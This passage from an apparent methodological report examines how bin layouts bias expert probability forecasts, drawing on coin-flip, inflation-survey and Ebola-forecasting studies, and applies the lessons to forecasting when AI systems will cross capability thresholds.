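| 3 (0–4, 5, 6–10) | 36% | 33% |
| 5 (0–3, 4, 5, 6, 7–10) | 28% | 32% |
| 11 (one for each number) | 20% | 28% |

The same people gave all four answers about the same flips, so differences between groups cannot explain the pattern. Hints in the questions are also an unlikely explanation, because participants were warned in the instructions that the numbers in the questions did not indicate which answers were likely.

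The formula fits these averages fairly well. Solving for w using the answers with three and eleven bins gives about 0.66 for the food-court customers and 0.21 for the students. With those values, the formula predicts 27% and 30% for five bins, close to the 28% and 32% that people gave. A w of 0.3 lies between the two groups' values and is therefore realistic, though these are rough estimates from group averages.

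In 99.8% of sets of a thousand coin flips, the number of heads falls between 451 and 549. The food-court customers gave that range a 40% probability when it was one of three bins and 19% when it was one of eleven. The students gave it 41% and 34%. Both groups' estimates were far too low with three bins and even lower with eleven.

Benjamin and colleagues argue that, despite the distortion, a person who gives one bin more probability than another in the same layout probably does believe it is more likely, and that the real gap is probably larger than the stated one. So a facilitator can trust which year got the most chips more than how many chips it got.

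### Inflation scales

Inflation forecasts are closer to forecasts of AI dates, because nobody can work out the right answer in advance. *Measuring Inflation Expectations* (Becker, Duersch and Eife, 2023) reports a survey of 1,301 Americans in December 2021, when American inflation was 7.2%. They gave the chance that inflation over the next year would fall in each of several intervals. The survey used 13 scales, with about 100 people on each. The standard scale, from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, has ten intervals centred on zero, with eight between −12% and 12% and an open one at each end. Four other scales had the same intervals shifted up or down.

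| Centre of the scale | Intervals below zero | Average probability of falling prices | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12% | 9 of 10 | 35.7% | −0.3% |
| −4% | 7 of 10 | 18.4% | 4.3% |
| 0% | 5 of 10 | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| 4% | 3 of 10 | 5.9% | 6.6% |
| 12% | 1 of 10 | 3.0% | 8.2% |

On the lowest scale, all positive inflation rates fell into one open-ended interval, so the average forecast there depends on how wide the researchers assumed that interval to be. The probability of falling prices does not depend on that assumption, and it was about twelve times as high on the lowest scale as on the highest.

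Straight afterwards, the same people said whether they expected prices to rise or fall, and gave a single best estimate. Nearly everyone in every group expected prices to rise, and the best estimates did not differ significantly between scales, even though the layout had changed people's histograms. A facilitator can easily check for this effect by asking separately for a best estimate and comparing it with the middle of the chips.

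On the lowest scale, someone who expected 6% inflation could place that forecast only in the last of the ten intervals shown. An AI researcher who expects a threshold to be reached in the 2040s would be in the same position if the bins stopped at 2033.

Equal shares cannot fully explain the results. Each step up the table, from the highest scale to the lowest, adds two intervals below zero, so the formula predicts that the probability of falling prices will rise by the same amount, 0.2w, each time. The actual rises were 2.8, 3.4, 9.0 and 17.3 percentage points. People seem to have also anchored on the scale, treating its middle as a reasonable value and moving too little away from it.

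Becker and colleagues consider two reasons for this. People may simply like the middle of any scale, or they may reasonably infer that the scale's designer put the plausible values in the centre. The unchanged answers to the later questions favour the first reason, since people who had learnt something from the scale should have kept using it. But moving the scale down by 12 points lowered the average forecast by 5.9 points, while moving it up by 12 raised the average by only 2.6. This asymmetry favours the second reason, since one would expect it if people weighed the scale's hint against what they already knew about inflation.

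When the researchers kept the scale where it was and only split intervals, the formula did better. Splitting the two intervals between −2% and 2% into four raised the total number from ten to twelve, and the probability of that range rose from 13.0% to 17.3%. The implied weight is

w = (0.173 − 0.130)/(4/12 − 2/10) ≈ 0.32.

Two other scales merged intervals near the centre, and the same calculation gives 0.36 and 0.53 for those. The rise to 17.3% was borderline significant statistically, but a finer split raised the figure to 20.5%. When the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, used the finer split in a June 2022 survey of German households, the probability they gave to the same range rose from 5.7% to 8.8%.

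People appeared more uncertain when the intervals were wider. The average standard deviation of a person's forecast was 3.1 percentage points on the standard scale, 6.1 when the intervals were twice as wide, and 1.8 when they were half as wide. Someone who expects inflation between 0% and 8% needs three intervals on the standard scale, but only one when the intervals are four times as wide. But people filled about six of the ten intervals on every scale.

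### Professional forecasters

It is unclear whether experts would be less affected by the bins than the public. Becker and colleagues found little sign that education, financial literacy or knowing the Federal Reserve's inflation target reduced the effect, although with 100 people per scale they could easily have missed a moderate reduction.

Better evidence comes from the American Survey of Professional Forecasters, which in 2014 halved its bins for one measure of inflation, from 1 percentage point to half a point, and left the bins for two other measures unchanged. *Survey Design and Professional Forecasters* (Knüppel and Pavlova, 2026) shows that measured uncertainty then fell for the first measure but not for the other two. The forecasters had filled four bins on average. They needed about eight of the narrower bins to express the same beliefs, but they filled five.

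Knüppel and Pavlova describe the effect with the equation σ = c·x^γ, where σ is the measured standard deviation, x is the bin width and c is a constant. If γ is 0, bin width makes no difference, and if it is 1, forecasters fill the same number of bins however wide they are. The estimate of γ is 0.56, so halving the bin width multiplies the standard deviation by 0.5^0.56 = 0.68, a reduction of about a third. For the American households who saw half-width intervals, the equivalent figure is 0.74.

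The bin layout affected the professionals only slightly less than the public, even though the professionals forecast inflation for a living and answer the same survey every quarter. Most AI researchers have far less practice at giving probabilities, so I expect them to be at least as sensitive to the bins. If a panel of AI researchers switched from yearly to half-yearly bins and responded as the economists did, its forecasts would look about a third more certain without anyone having learnt anything.

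### Choosing bins for an AI question

The facilitator first has to decide where the range ends. In the example with S = 15% and w = 0.3, replacing the one late bin with yearly bins up to 2040 and a final open bin would give late dates 8 of the 15 bins. The stated probability of a late date would rise from 14% to 8 × 0.3/15 + 0.7 × 0.15, or about 27%. Ending the yearly bins earlier would lower that probability. No endpoint is neutral, because any layout implies an equal share for each of its bins.

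For quantities that grow exponentially, the choice between equal-width and doubling bins can also affect the forecast. Suppose the question is how long a software task AI systems will be able to complete by some date, measured by the hours a skilled programmer would need. With seven 16-hour bins and an open-ended eighth, six bins would lie above 32 hours. With eight bins that double, from "under 2 hours" and "2 to 4" up to "64 to 128" and "over 128", only three would. A researcher with w = 0.3 who believes there is a 40% chance of passing 32 hours would state about 51% on the first layout and 39% on the second.

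I think doubling bins are the better choice for a growing quantity such as task length. If task length doubles at a steady pace, each bin except the two at the ends covers the same amount of time, so equal shares give each of those periods the same probability. With bins of equal width, most of the bins cover the last few doublings, which pushes forecasts towards fast growth. I base this on the formula, because none of the experiments described here compared the two layouts for a growing quantity.

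When date bins have unequal widths, a taller pile of chips doesn't always mean a higher probability per year. If each chip represents 5%, four chips in a four-year bin represent 5% a year, while three chips in a single-year bin represent 15% a year. Becker and colleagues found that 112 of 1,279 answers had one peak on the scale people saw but two peaks after adjusting for the widths of the intervals. Probably few of those people meant to forecast two peaks.

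With w = 0.3, splitting "2034 or later, or never" into two bins raises their combined probability from about 14% to 17%. That increase seems acceptable, because "never" is a different kind of answer from a date and a separate bin shows how much of the probability belongs to it.

Asking first whether the threshold will ever be reached, as a separate yes-or-no question, could distort the forecast more. Equal shares would then be one half each, so a researcher who believes there is a 2% chance of "never" would state 0.3/2 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 16%. Benjamin and colleagues saw this kind of inflation when they asked about rare results one at a time. For numbers of heads whose true probabilities were between 0.1% and 4.4%, food-court customers gave average probabilities of 18% to 28%, and students gave 4% to 12%. Asking afterwards how many of the late chips mean "never" is safer, because the answer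 cannot exceed the number of late chips already placed.

### Remedies

The inflation experiments are a good reason to ask for the expert's limits before drawing any bins, because the answers went most wrong when the scale was far from what people expected. Becker, Duersch and colleagues, in *Personalizing probabilistic survey scales*, found that scales centred on zero distorted households' answers during the high inflation of 2022 and 2023, biasing estimates of both the average forecast and the uncertainty. Their two large randomized experiments support moving the scale towards the inflation households currently expect.

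An expert's overprecision can still affect the histogram when she sets her own range. If she sets her limits half as far apart as she should and the facilitator divides the range into the usual ten bins, each bin will be half as wide as it should be. If she responded to bin width as the professional forecasters did, she would then report about a third less uncertainty. In a group, a shared range wide enough for everyone may not suit any individual member.

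Drawing bins that the expert considers about equally likely should help more. If S equals 1/n for every bin, the formula gives P = 1/n whatever the value of w, so the pull towards equal shares does not distort the forecast. The coin-flip results partly support this. In the five-bin layout, the two outer bins each had a true probability of 17%, and the students gave them 16% on average, though they overrated the middle bin. Benjamin and colleagues knew the odds when they drew those bins, but a facilitator would first have to ask the expert for rough quartiles, and using the chips after that may not be worth the extra effort.

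Removing the bins also changes the answers. Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024) asked the same American households one question with bins and another built around scenarios, and the two questions produced different distributions of expected inflation. The gap was smaller for unemployment. They attribute much of the difference to priming by the bins. Smithson and Segale, in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, found partition dependence even when people gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single figure.

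Using several layouts is a good way to measure the effect. If half of a panel sees one late bin out of eight and the other half sees four out of eleven, the difference between the two groups' average probabilities for the late bins, divided by 4/11 − 1/8, estimates w. This works badly for one person because chips are too coarse. The researcher in the example would round 14% to three chips and 21% to four, which implies a w of 0.21 instead of 0.3, and a difference of two chips would imply 0.42. Averages over a few dozen people would be much steadier. Averaging the forecasts from the two layouts is less useful because the result still depends on which layouts the facilitator picked.

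Once an analyst has an estimate of w, she can try to undo the bias by solving the formula for S:

S = (P − w/n)/(1 − w).

Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, fitted a fuller version, which also allows for people anchoring on their answers to earlier questions, to two sets of expert answers. The correction can give impossible results when applied to a single histogram. With eight bins and w = 0.3, one chip in a bin becomes a belief of 1.8%, but an empty bin becomes −5.4%. An expert who leaves a bin empty has given no weight to the equal share for that bin, so one value of w cannot describe her whole histogram.

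Correction has worked better for group averages. Knüppel and Pavlova divided the economists' measured uncertainty by x^0.56 to remove the effect of bin width. This was bound to remove the sudden drop in 2014, because they had used that drop to estimate the exponent. But it also removed the visible drop in 1992, when the survey cut its bins from 2 percentage points to 1, a change they had not used in the estimate. They could make this correction only because the survey had changed its bins when they had good reason to think true uncertainty had stayed the same. Organizers of an AI panel could get the same information in a single round by randomly assigning members different bin layouts.

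## Economists' inflation forecasts: decades of bins checked against outcomes

Economists have been forecasting inflation by assigning probabilities to bins since 1968, and the outcomes of nearly all their forecasts are now known. They give percentages instead of placing chips, but the task has the same form.

### The two surveys

The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started the American Survey of Professional Forecasters, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. Each quarter the panel gives best estimates for many variables and assigns probabilities to ranges of values for five: economic growth, unemployment and three measures of inflation (Philadelphia Fed, *Data Files*). In May 2024 the panel gave an average probability of 40%, equivalent to eight of 20 chips in one bin, that core inflation, which leaves out food and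 energy prices, would be between 2.5% and 2.9% that year (Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed, *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?*, Liberty Street Economics, 2024).

The forecasters are anonymous, but according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each has a confidential ID number, so researchers can follow one person's forecasts over time.

The European Central Bank (ECB) began a similar survey in 1999, covering inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area. Allayioti, Arioli and colleagues report an average of 58 respondents per round in *A look back at 25 years of the ECB SPF*. Most respondents take their best estimates for the next year or two from models and adjust them by judgement. Their probability distributions come mainly from judgement, whether they are forecasting one year ahead or five, so they are closer to AI researchers placing chips than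 their training in economic modelling might suggest.

### The probability integral transform

The usual tool for checking a forecast distribution against an outcome is the probability integral transform, which is the probability the forecaster gave to values at or below the outcome.

Suppose an economist gives a 10% probability to inflation below 1%, 30% to 1–2%, 40% to 2–3%, 15% to 3–4% and 5% to anything higher. Inflation turns out to be 2.5%. She gave 10% + 30% = 40% to values below 2%. The outcome is halfway through the 2–3% bin, so if we assume she would spread that bin's 40% evenly, she gave 20% to values between 2% and 2.5%. The transform is 40% + 20% = 60%, or 0.60.

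The analyst repeats this for many forecasts. If the economist is calibrated, the results will be spread evenly between 0 and 1, because outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of her distributions 10% of the time, in the next tenth another 10% of the time, and so on. In symbols, if F is the cumulative distribution and Y is the outcome, then for any u between 0 and 1

P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = u.

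The invented counts below show what the results of 20 forecasts might look like for four economists.

| Transform | Calibrated | Overprecise | Forecasts too low | Distributions too wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 1 |

When an economist's forecasts are too precise, outcomes often land in the tails of the forecast distribution, so the counts form a U. When the forecasts are too low, outcomes cluster at the top of the distribution.

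Real counts are never this tidy, but if the forecasts were independent, a calibrated economist would see 14 or more of 20 outcomes fall in the two outer groups less than 1% of the time. Inflation forecasts are not independent, because two one-year forecasts made three months apart cover nine of the same months, and one shock can cause errors in several rounds in a row. A hundred quarterly forecasts therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones.

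Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out over a long period. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, warn that the transforms can look evenly spread overall if forecasts are too low for some years and then too high. Something similar happened to the European panel's one-year-ahead best estimates, which were too low by an average of 0.33 percentage points in 1999–2008 and too high by 0.16 in 2009–2019. The average error over the whole period was only 0.08.

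### A score for near misses

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the bin that contained the outcome. Suppose inflation turns out to be 3.4%, and two economists each gave 10% to the 3–4% bin and 10% to the 1–2% bin. The first put the remaining 80% on 2–3%, and the second put it on inflation below 1%. Both score ln 0.10 = −2.30, although the first put most of the probability much closer to the outcome.

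The ranked probability score gives credit for being close. It compares running totals at every edge between two bins:

RPS = Σ (Pₖ − Oₖ)².

Pₖ is the probability the forecaster gave to values below edge k, and Oₖ is 1 if the outcome was below that edge and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. With edges at 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%, the first economist's running totals are 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1, and the outcome's are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Her score is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. The second economist's totals are 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1, which give a score of 2.26.

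Each term is the Brier score for a yes-or-no question, such as whether inflation will be below 3%, so the total is also a proper scoring rule. It stays finite even when the outcome falls in an empty bin, so it suits forecasts made with few chips.

### Cautious groups, overconfident individuals

Diebold, Tay and Wallis (1997), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts of Inflation*, applied the transform to the American panel's average distributions from the late 1960s onwards. The forecasters overestimated the chance that inflation would be far lower than they expected. In the later years they overestimated the chance of a large surprise in either direction, which means their distributions had become too wide. The errors also came in runs, although the forecasters eventually adapted.

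Wide distributions may seem to contradict the many findings of overprecision, but an average distribution can be too wide even when its members' distributions are not. The variance of a linear pool with equal weights is

average individual variance + variance of the individual means.

If two economists each have a standard deviation of 0.5 points but expect 2% and 3% inflation, the pool's variance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 0.71. The group looks less certain than either economist because their expectations differ.

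Del Negro and two coauthors studied individual forecasts of growth and inflation from the American panel, covering 1982 to 2022. They divided each squared error by the forecaster's stated variance, a ratio that should average one if the stated variances were accurate. For forecasts one to two years ahead, it averaged between two and four, so the errors were typically 1.4 to 2 times as large as the stated standard deviations implied. If the distributions were bell curves centred on the right value, a 90% range would then contain the outcome only about 59% to 76% of the time. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ratio averaged below one, so the forecasters were slightly more accurate than they thought.

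The result for inflation is much less certain than the result for growth. Squared errors give a lot of weight to a few bad years, and the margins of error for inflation always included a ratio of one. But forecasters still showed too little uncertainty at long horizons and too much at short ones when the researchers left out the pandemic.

*Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, a study of 16,559 forecasts, found that forecasters were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). When they were 100% confident, they were still wrong about a third of the time. In the roulette method, this corresponds to putting all 20 chips in one bin when the outcome falls in another. Part of the gap between 53% and 23% must come from forecasts centred on the wrong value. Wider distributions would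 have made these errors less serious but would not have corrected them.

### Rounding and fitted curves

Professional forecasters often round their probabilities, sometimes to multiples of 10%. A forecaster who believes p but reports q worsens her expected Brier score by (q − p)². Rounding to the nearest 10% moves a probability by at most 5 points, so it adds at most 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected score. With 20 chips, the rounding is to the nearest 5% and adds at most about 0.0006. Both are tiny compared with 0.21, the expected score of someone who believes 30% and reports exactly that. Less accurate forecasters tend to round more, but the rounding accounts for little of their extra error. Rounding a small probability down to zero is more serious under the logarithmic score, because the penalty is infinite if the event happens.

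Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, fitted a flexible curve to forecasts that used three or more bins and a triangle to those that used one or two. They then compared the centre of each distribution with the forecaster's separate best estimate. When the two disagreed, the best estimate was usually more optimistic, with higher growth or lower inflation.

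Some of these disagreements can be seen without fitting a curve. In the example with 40% of the probability below 2% and 80% below 3%, the median has to be between 2% and 3%. A best estimate of 1.8% could not be the economist's median, whatever curve the analyst chose.

Uncertainty is harder to read from the bins. Suppose a forecaster puts 100% in a bin one percentage point wide. The variance is 1/12 if the analyst spreads the probability evenly across the bin, but 1/24 if the analyst uses a symmetrical triangle. The triangle therefore doubles the ratio of squared error to stated variance, so the forecaster could look twice as overconfident because of the analyst's choice. Del Negro likewise found that replacing his flexible method with a standard beta curve made a big difference, especially at long horizons.

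### The surge of 2021 to 2023

*Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) compares the American panel's forecasts with those of a neural network. Early in 2021 the panel expected inflation of 2.2% over the next year, but it was 7.3%. The network did better while inflation was rising, with forecasts of 3.8% and 3.9%, but these were still far too low. The economists predicted the later fall better than the network did.

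Few others predicted the surge. The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025) found large forecast errors among households, professional forecasters and Federal Reserve policymakers. According to *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), most forecasters began raising their forecasts only in the second half of 2021, well after inflation had started to climb.

The forecasters' best estimates were just as wrong, so the bins don't explain these misses. But forecasters could have widened their distributions when they realized how unusual conditions were. The American panel doubled its stated uncertainty about growth in 2020, but its stated uncertainty about inflation did not rise much between 2020 and 2022, even as most members sharply raised their forecasts.

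The European forecasters reacted more strongly, but inflation was soon too high for their bins. Their average forecast for 2022 was 3.0% in the January round (ECB, 2022) and doubled in April, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

| Round in 2022 | Average forecast for 2022 | Highest bin |
|---|---|---|
| January | 3.0% | 4% or more |
| April | 6.0% | 4% or more |
| July | 7.3% | 5% or more |
| October | 8.3% | 5% or more |

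From April onwards, the average forecast was inside the open-ended top bin. The ECB (2022) had kept the existing bins in April to limit changes to the questionnaire, and warned respondents that most of their probability for 2022 would fall in the last bin. Keeping the bins avoided the risk that new ones would substantially change people's answers, but it meant that a respondent who expected 5% inflation and one who expected 10% could fill in identical histograms.

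Inflation in 2022 was 8.4%. If an economist put 90% in the top bin in April, the transform (the probability she gave to inflation at or below the actual figure) could be anywhere from 0.10 to 1, depending on how she would have divided that 90% within the bin. Her histogram therefore doesn't show whether 8.4% was near the middle of her expectations or far above them. Only the panel's separate best estimates show that its forecast rose by 2.3 points between April and October.

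The top bin was still useful for forecasts of later years. In October, the ECB (2022) reported that the average probability of inflation of 5% or more two years ahead had risen from 1.4% to 6.8% in one quarter. One person with 20 chips cannot express a probability of 1.4%, but a panel's average can be that low when some members place a chip in the bin and most do not.

The panel also expected the surge to end sooner than it did. In April 2022, with inflation at 7.5%, the average forecast for March 2023 was 2.8%. The actual figure was 6.9%.

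Statistical models had similar problems. Grob and colleagues tested models of inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, and found that calibration failed in distinct episodes rather than steadily. Simple models were generally well calibrated. Bayesian vector autoregressions, which are more elaborate, tended to be overconfident and failed badly in the euro area after the pandemic. A long record of good calibration is therefore weak evidence of how a forecaster will do when the economy starts to behave differently.

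### Have forecasters learned from the outcomes?

Allayioti and colleagues applied the transform to the European panel's average distributions and found too many outcomes in the tails and too few in the middle. From 1999 to 2008, outcomes fell too often in the upper tail, and since then they have moved between the two tails. Comparing the width of the distributions with the size of the errors gives a rough idea of whether the problem has shrunk. The errors are for forecasts one year ahead, while the widths are for horizons from the next calendar year to about five years.

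| Period | Stated standard deviation | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2008 | 0.5 to 0.6 points | 0.92 points |
| 2009–2019 | 0.65 to 0.75 points | 0.81 points |
| 2020–2023 | about 0.9 points | 4.43 points |

The panel seems to have learned something between the first two periods. Its distributions widened after the financial crisis while its errors shrank a little, so its stated uncertainty nearly matched its errors. Respondents attributed the wider distributions mainly to a more uncertain economy, but some also credited a better assessment of the uncertainty. Errors then grew to about five times the stated standard deviation.

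American forecasters made the opposite adjustment in the 1980s and early 1990s, when their stated uncertainty about growth fell, probably because they were gradually learning that the economy had become calmer. Forecasters on both continents appear to adjust to the conditions they have recently experienced, which helps only as long as those conditions last.

Published outcomes can improve forecasts only if forecasters use them. More than two-thirds of the European respondents to a 2023 questionnaire said they check the accuracy of their best estimates, but very few check their probability distributions. Allayioti and colleagues review a study of growth forecasts which found that individuals had little idea whether they were good or bad forecasters. Errors in best estimates can also last for years. Fisher, Melosi and Rast (2025), in *Long-Run Inflation Expectations*, found that professional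 forecasters overreact to news and make persistent, predictable errors.

The probabilities have some value. In another study in the same review, the panel's probability forecasts of growth and unemployment one year ahead beat a simple statistical benchmark, but its inflation forecasts did not consistently do so. When other researchers combined the survey with statistical models, the forecasters' single best estimates improved the models' forecasts considerably, while their probability distributions added little.

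The panel will soon get another test of its habit of predicting a quick return to normal. Energy prices pushed euro area inflation to 3% in April 2026, and Reuters reported in May that the forecasters expected it to average 2.7% for the year and 2.1% in 2027.

### From inflation to AI thresholds

Analysts get a new inflation outcome every quarter. The definition of inflation is fairly stable, though the Philadelphia Fed warns users of its data about important changes to it over the years. AI first crosses a given capability threshold only once, so each forecaster gets one transform per threshold. If 50 researchers forecast when the same threshold will be crossed, their 50 transforms all depend on one event.

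Analysts could combine forecasts for many thresholds, but the outcomes would be linked. If AI progress speeds up, systems will probably reach most thresholds earlier than forecast, just as one burst of inflation made economists' forecasts wrong in several consecutive rounds. Economists also had reason to expect inflation to return to about 2% because central banks aim for that figure, whereas no institution steers AI capabilities towards a published target.

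Checking only the thresholds that AI systems have already crossed can also bias the results. Suppose the AI researcher from the earlier example, who gave a 30% probability of crossing by the end of 2028, made the same forecast for 100 thresholds and was perfectly calibrated. By the end of 2028, AI systems would have crossed about 30 of them, and the transforms for those 30 would all be 0.30 or lower. An analyst who looked only at those 30 would wrongly conclude that she had underestimated the pace of progress. The analyst has to include the other 70, whose transforms are so far known only to be above 0.30.

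Questions with a fixed date avoid this. A researcher can place chips on how long a software task AI systems will be able to complete at the end of 2027, or give the probability that systems will cross a threshold by that date. Both forecasts resolve on schedule, as inflation forecasts do. The facilitator would need to leave plenty of room at the top of the scale for task lengths, because European inflation rose too high for its bins within months, and a quantity that keeps doubling could do the same between survey rounds.

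## Ebola experts forecasting case thresholds, 2019 to 2020

During an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, experts placed chips to forecast how many cases each area would have in the following month. Munday, Rosello and colleagues converted the chips into probabilities that cases would reach each of four thresholds, and scored those probabilities against the outcomes (*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, 2025). A forecast of whether AI systems will reach a capability threshold by a fixed date has the same form.

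The epidemic began in August 2018 and caused over 3,300 reported cases and 2,100 deaths. The study ran from November 2019 to March 2020, when the epidemic was fading. One paragraph of the results mistakenly gives dates in 2024 and 2025. The researchers hoped to help choose sites for a vaccine trial, which needed places that Ebola had not reached but soon might.

### From chips to probabilities

Alicia Rosello conducted 40 interviews with 15 experts over WhatsApp. Eight experts worked for the World Health Organization (WHO), four for the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, two for Médecins Sans Frontières and one for the Congolese health ministry. Ten had worked in infectious disease epidemiology for more than five years. In about half of the interviews, the expert was in the outbreak area or had been there in the previous two weeks, but four of the 15 experts had never been there.

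After a pilot of three interviews in November, eight to ten experts took part each month. They saw a map of recent cases in each health zone, a small geographical area. They then used the MATCH web tool to place 20 chips in bins that ran from 0 to 50 cases in steps of two. They did this for each zone with a case in the previous two weeks and for the city of Goma, and could add other zones they thought were at risk.

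Each threshold was at the edge of a bin, so the researchers could calculate the probability of reaching it by counting the chips at or above it, without fitting a curve. Suppose an expert puts 8 chips on 0–1 cases, 5 on 2–3, 3 on 4–5, 2 on 6–7, 1 on 8–9 and 1 on 12–13. Twelve of her 20 chips are at two cases or more, so she gives a 60% probability to reaching that threshold. She gives 20% to six or more, 5% to ten or more and 0% to 20 or more. If the zone then has five cases, her Brier scores for the four thresholds are 0.16, 0.04, 0.0025 and 0.

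The researchers made the same forecasts with two mathematical models. In both, new cases in a zone depend on recent cases there and in other zones. The gravity model weights each pair of zones by PᵢPⱼ/dᵏ, where Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their populations and d is the distance between them, so large, close zones have more influence. In the adjacency model, only neighbouring zones affect each other. The researchers fitted both models to the previous 60 days of data, simulated the next month 1,000 times and counted how often each zone reached each threshold. The smallest nonzero probability a model could give was therefore 0.1%, compared with 5% for an expert.

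### Why high thresholds got better scores

The experts' individual Brier scores ranged from 0 to 0.6, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. As a group, the experts did best at the 20-case threshold and worst at the two-case threshold, but this does not mean they understood large outbreaks better than small ones.

Rare events are easy to score well on. The experts who took part from December to March all rated the same 27 combinations of zone and month. The table below shows how many of these crossed each threshold, inferred from the case counts. The third column gives the score of a forecaster who always gave the overall rate of crossings as the probability. If that rate is p, the score is p(1 − p).

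| Threshold | Crossings out of 27 | Score from the rate alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cases | 7 (26%) | 0.19 |
| 6 cases | 4 (15%) | 0.13 |
| 10 cases | 3 (11%) | 0.10 |
| 20 cases | 2 (7%) | 0.07 |

A Brier score of 0.10 would be good at the lowest threshold and poor at the highest. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) corrects for this with the Brier skill score, 1 − BS/[p(1 − p)], where BS is the forecaster's Brier score and p is the rate at which the threshold is exceeded. The skill score is zero for someone who always forecasts p and negative for someone who does worse.

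The table adds up to 16 crossings out of 108, although slides that Munday and colleagues presented in 2024 give 15. The 108 outcomes amount to far fewer separate tests, because a zone that reaches 20 cases has also crossed the three lower thresholds. All 16 crossings come from seven combinations of zone and month.

### The hazard gap

The Brier score does not show whether forecasts were generally too high or too low. For that, Munday and colleagues used the hazard gap, which is the expected number of crossings minus the actual number:

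HG = Σ p − Σ o.

Here p is the probability that a zone crosses the threshold, and o is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. A positive gap means the expert expected too many crossings.

The February forecasts for the two-case threshold can be worked by hand from the averages that Munday and colleagues gave in the 2024 version of the paper. The experts gave Beni at least 70%, Mabalako at least 60%, and six other zones more than 50% each. The expected number of crossings was therefore more than

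0.70 + 0.60 + 6 × 0.50 = 4.3.

Only Beni reported any cases, so the gap was more than 4.3 − 1 = 3.3, and the three remaining zones could only make it larger. The group's Brier score for these 11 forecasts was at least 0.17, while forecasting 0% for every zone would have scored 0.09.

For December, the experts gave Mabalako an 82% chance of crossing the threshold, Mandima 72%, Kalunguta 54% and Mambasa 53%, with Beni between Mandima and Mabalako. These probabilities add up to about 3.4 expected crossings, and four zones crossed. The experts therefore expected slightly too few, unless they also gave Goma about 60% or more. They overestimated later, as the epidemic died down. In March, when no zone had a case, the highest average probability was 33%, for Beni, so they expected between 0.33 and 1.32 crossings across the four zones.

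Large errors can cancel out and leave a gap near zero. Mandima had no cases in December by the study's count, and its 72% forecast offset low forecasts elsewhere. An expert who gave 100% to a zone that stayed below the threshold and 0% to one that crossed it would have a gap of zero and the worst possible Brier score.

### Too high at two cases, too low at twenty

Over the whole period, the experts overestimated the chance of reaching two cases and underestimated the chance of reaching 20. Munday and colleagues found this pattern in 12 of the 15 experts, but found no clear bias in the models. They suggest that the experts were cautious about the virus spreading to new places but confident that responders would contain it quickly.

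The bins may have contributed to the first error. Of the 25 bins, 24 covered two cases or more, so experts who spread their chips too evenly would have put too many in that range. But 15 of the bins covered 20 cases or more, so spreading chips too evenly should also have raised the forecasts for the highest threshold. The timing of the overestimates fits better with experts adjusting slowly as the epidemic faded.

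The evidence for the second error is weak. Only two of the 27 combinations reached 20 cases. If neither had, no expert's gap could have been negative, because probabilities cannot fall below zero. The 12 experts' results are also not independent, because they were mostly forecasting the same few outbreaks.

### The group and the models

No individual expert beat the group average overall. The average was a linear pool with equal weights, which can score worse than its best member. Experts 3 and 10 did best at the two-case threshold and experts 13 and 14 did best at the higher ones, so an organizer would have had little basis for choosing one expert in advance.

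The expert group did about as well as the two models. The gravity model had the best overall score at the two-case threshold, ahead of every expert, and the models were slightly better at ranking zones by risk. But in March both models did much worse than the experts, who generally expected a quiet month.

The models used data up to the last day before the forecast month, while some experts gave their forecasts as much as two weeks earlier, with less recent information. Some experts may also have seen the gravity and adjacency forecasts on the researchers' online dashboard, so the two sets of forecasts may not have been independent. A reviewer, in comments published with Munday and colleagues' article, added that the experts may have learned about local patterns of transmission during the outbreak. If so, they might have done worse at the start.

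For zones outside the main list, the experts' average forecast beat the models every month. If an expert did not name a zone, the researchers counted that as a 0% forecast, which was nearly always right. The only such zones to pass the two-case threshold were Butembo and Katwa, in December. Two of the ten experts named them, with probabilities of about 50%, so the group average was about 10%. Seven experts named Oicha, which did not pass the threshold. For someone choosing a trial site, missing the two zones that passed the threshold would matter more than a good score on dozens that did not.

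### Beni in January

Beni had 22 cases in January, but the experts' average probability for 20 or more was 0%. One chip from any of the eight experts would have raised that average to about 0.6% (5%/8), so it seems that none of their 160 chips was on 20 or more cases.

The forecast was understandable. According to WHO's *Ebola virus disease* (2020), an update from 2 January, none of the 40 cases in the previous three weeks were in Beni. Then three people there fell ill in the week of 6 to 12 January, Beni's first cases in 29 days. ReliefWeb's *Democratic Republic of Congo* (2020), a summary of WHO's situation report, calls the new cases in the two affected zones outside Mabalako "not unexpected" because of known links between Mabalako and Beni. By 28 January, WHO was calling Beni the epidemic's hotspot, with 18 of the 28 cases in the previous three weeks. Those 18 cases belonged to a chain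 of transmission that had started in Mabalako, where one person's relapse had already led to many infections in December. The only two crossings of the 20-case threshold therefore appear to have come largely from one chain.

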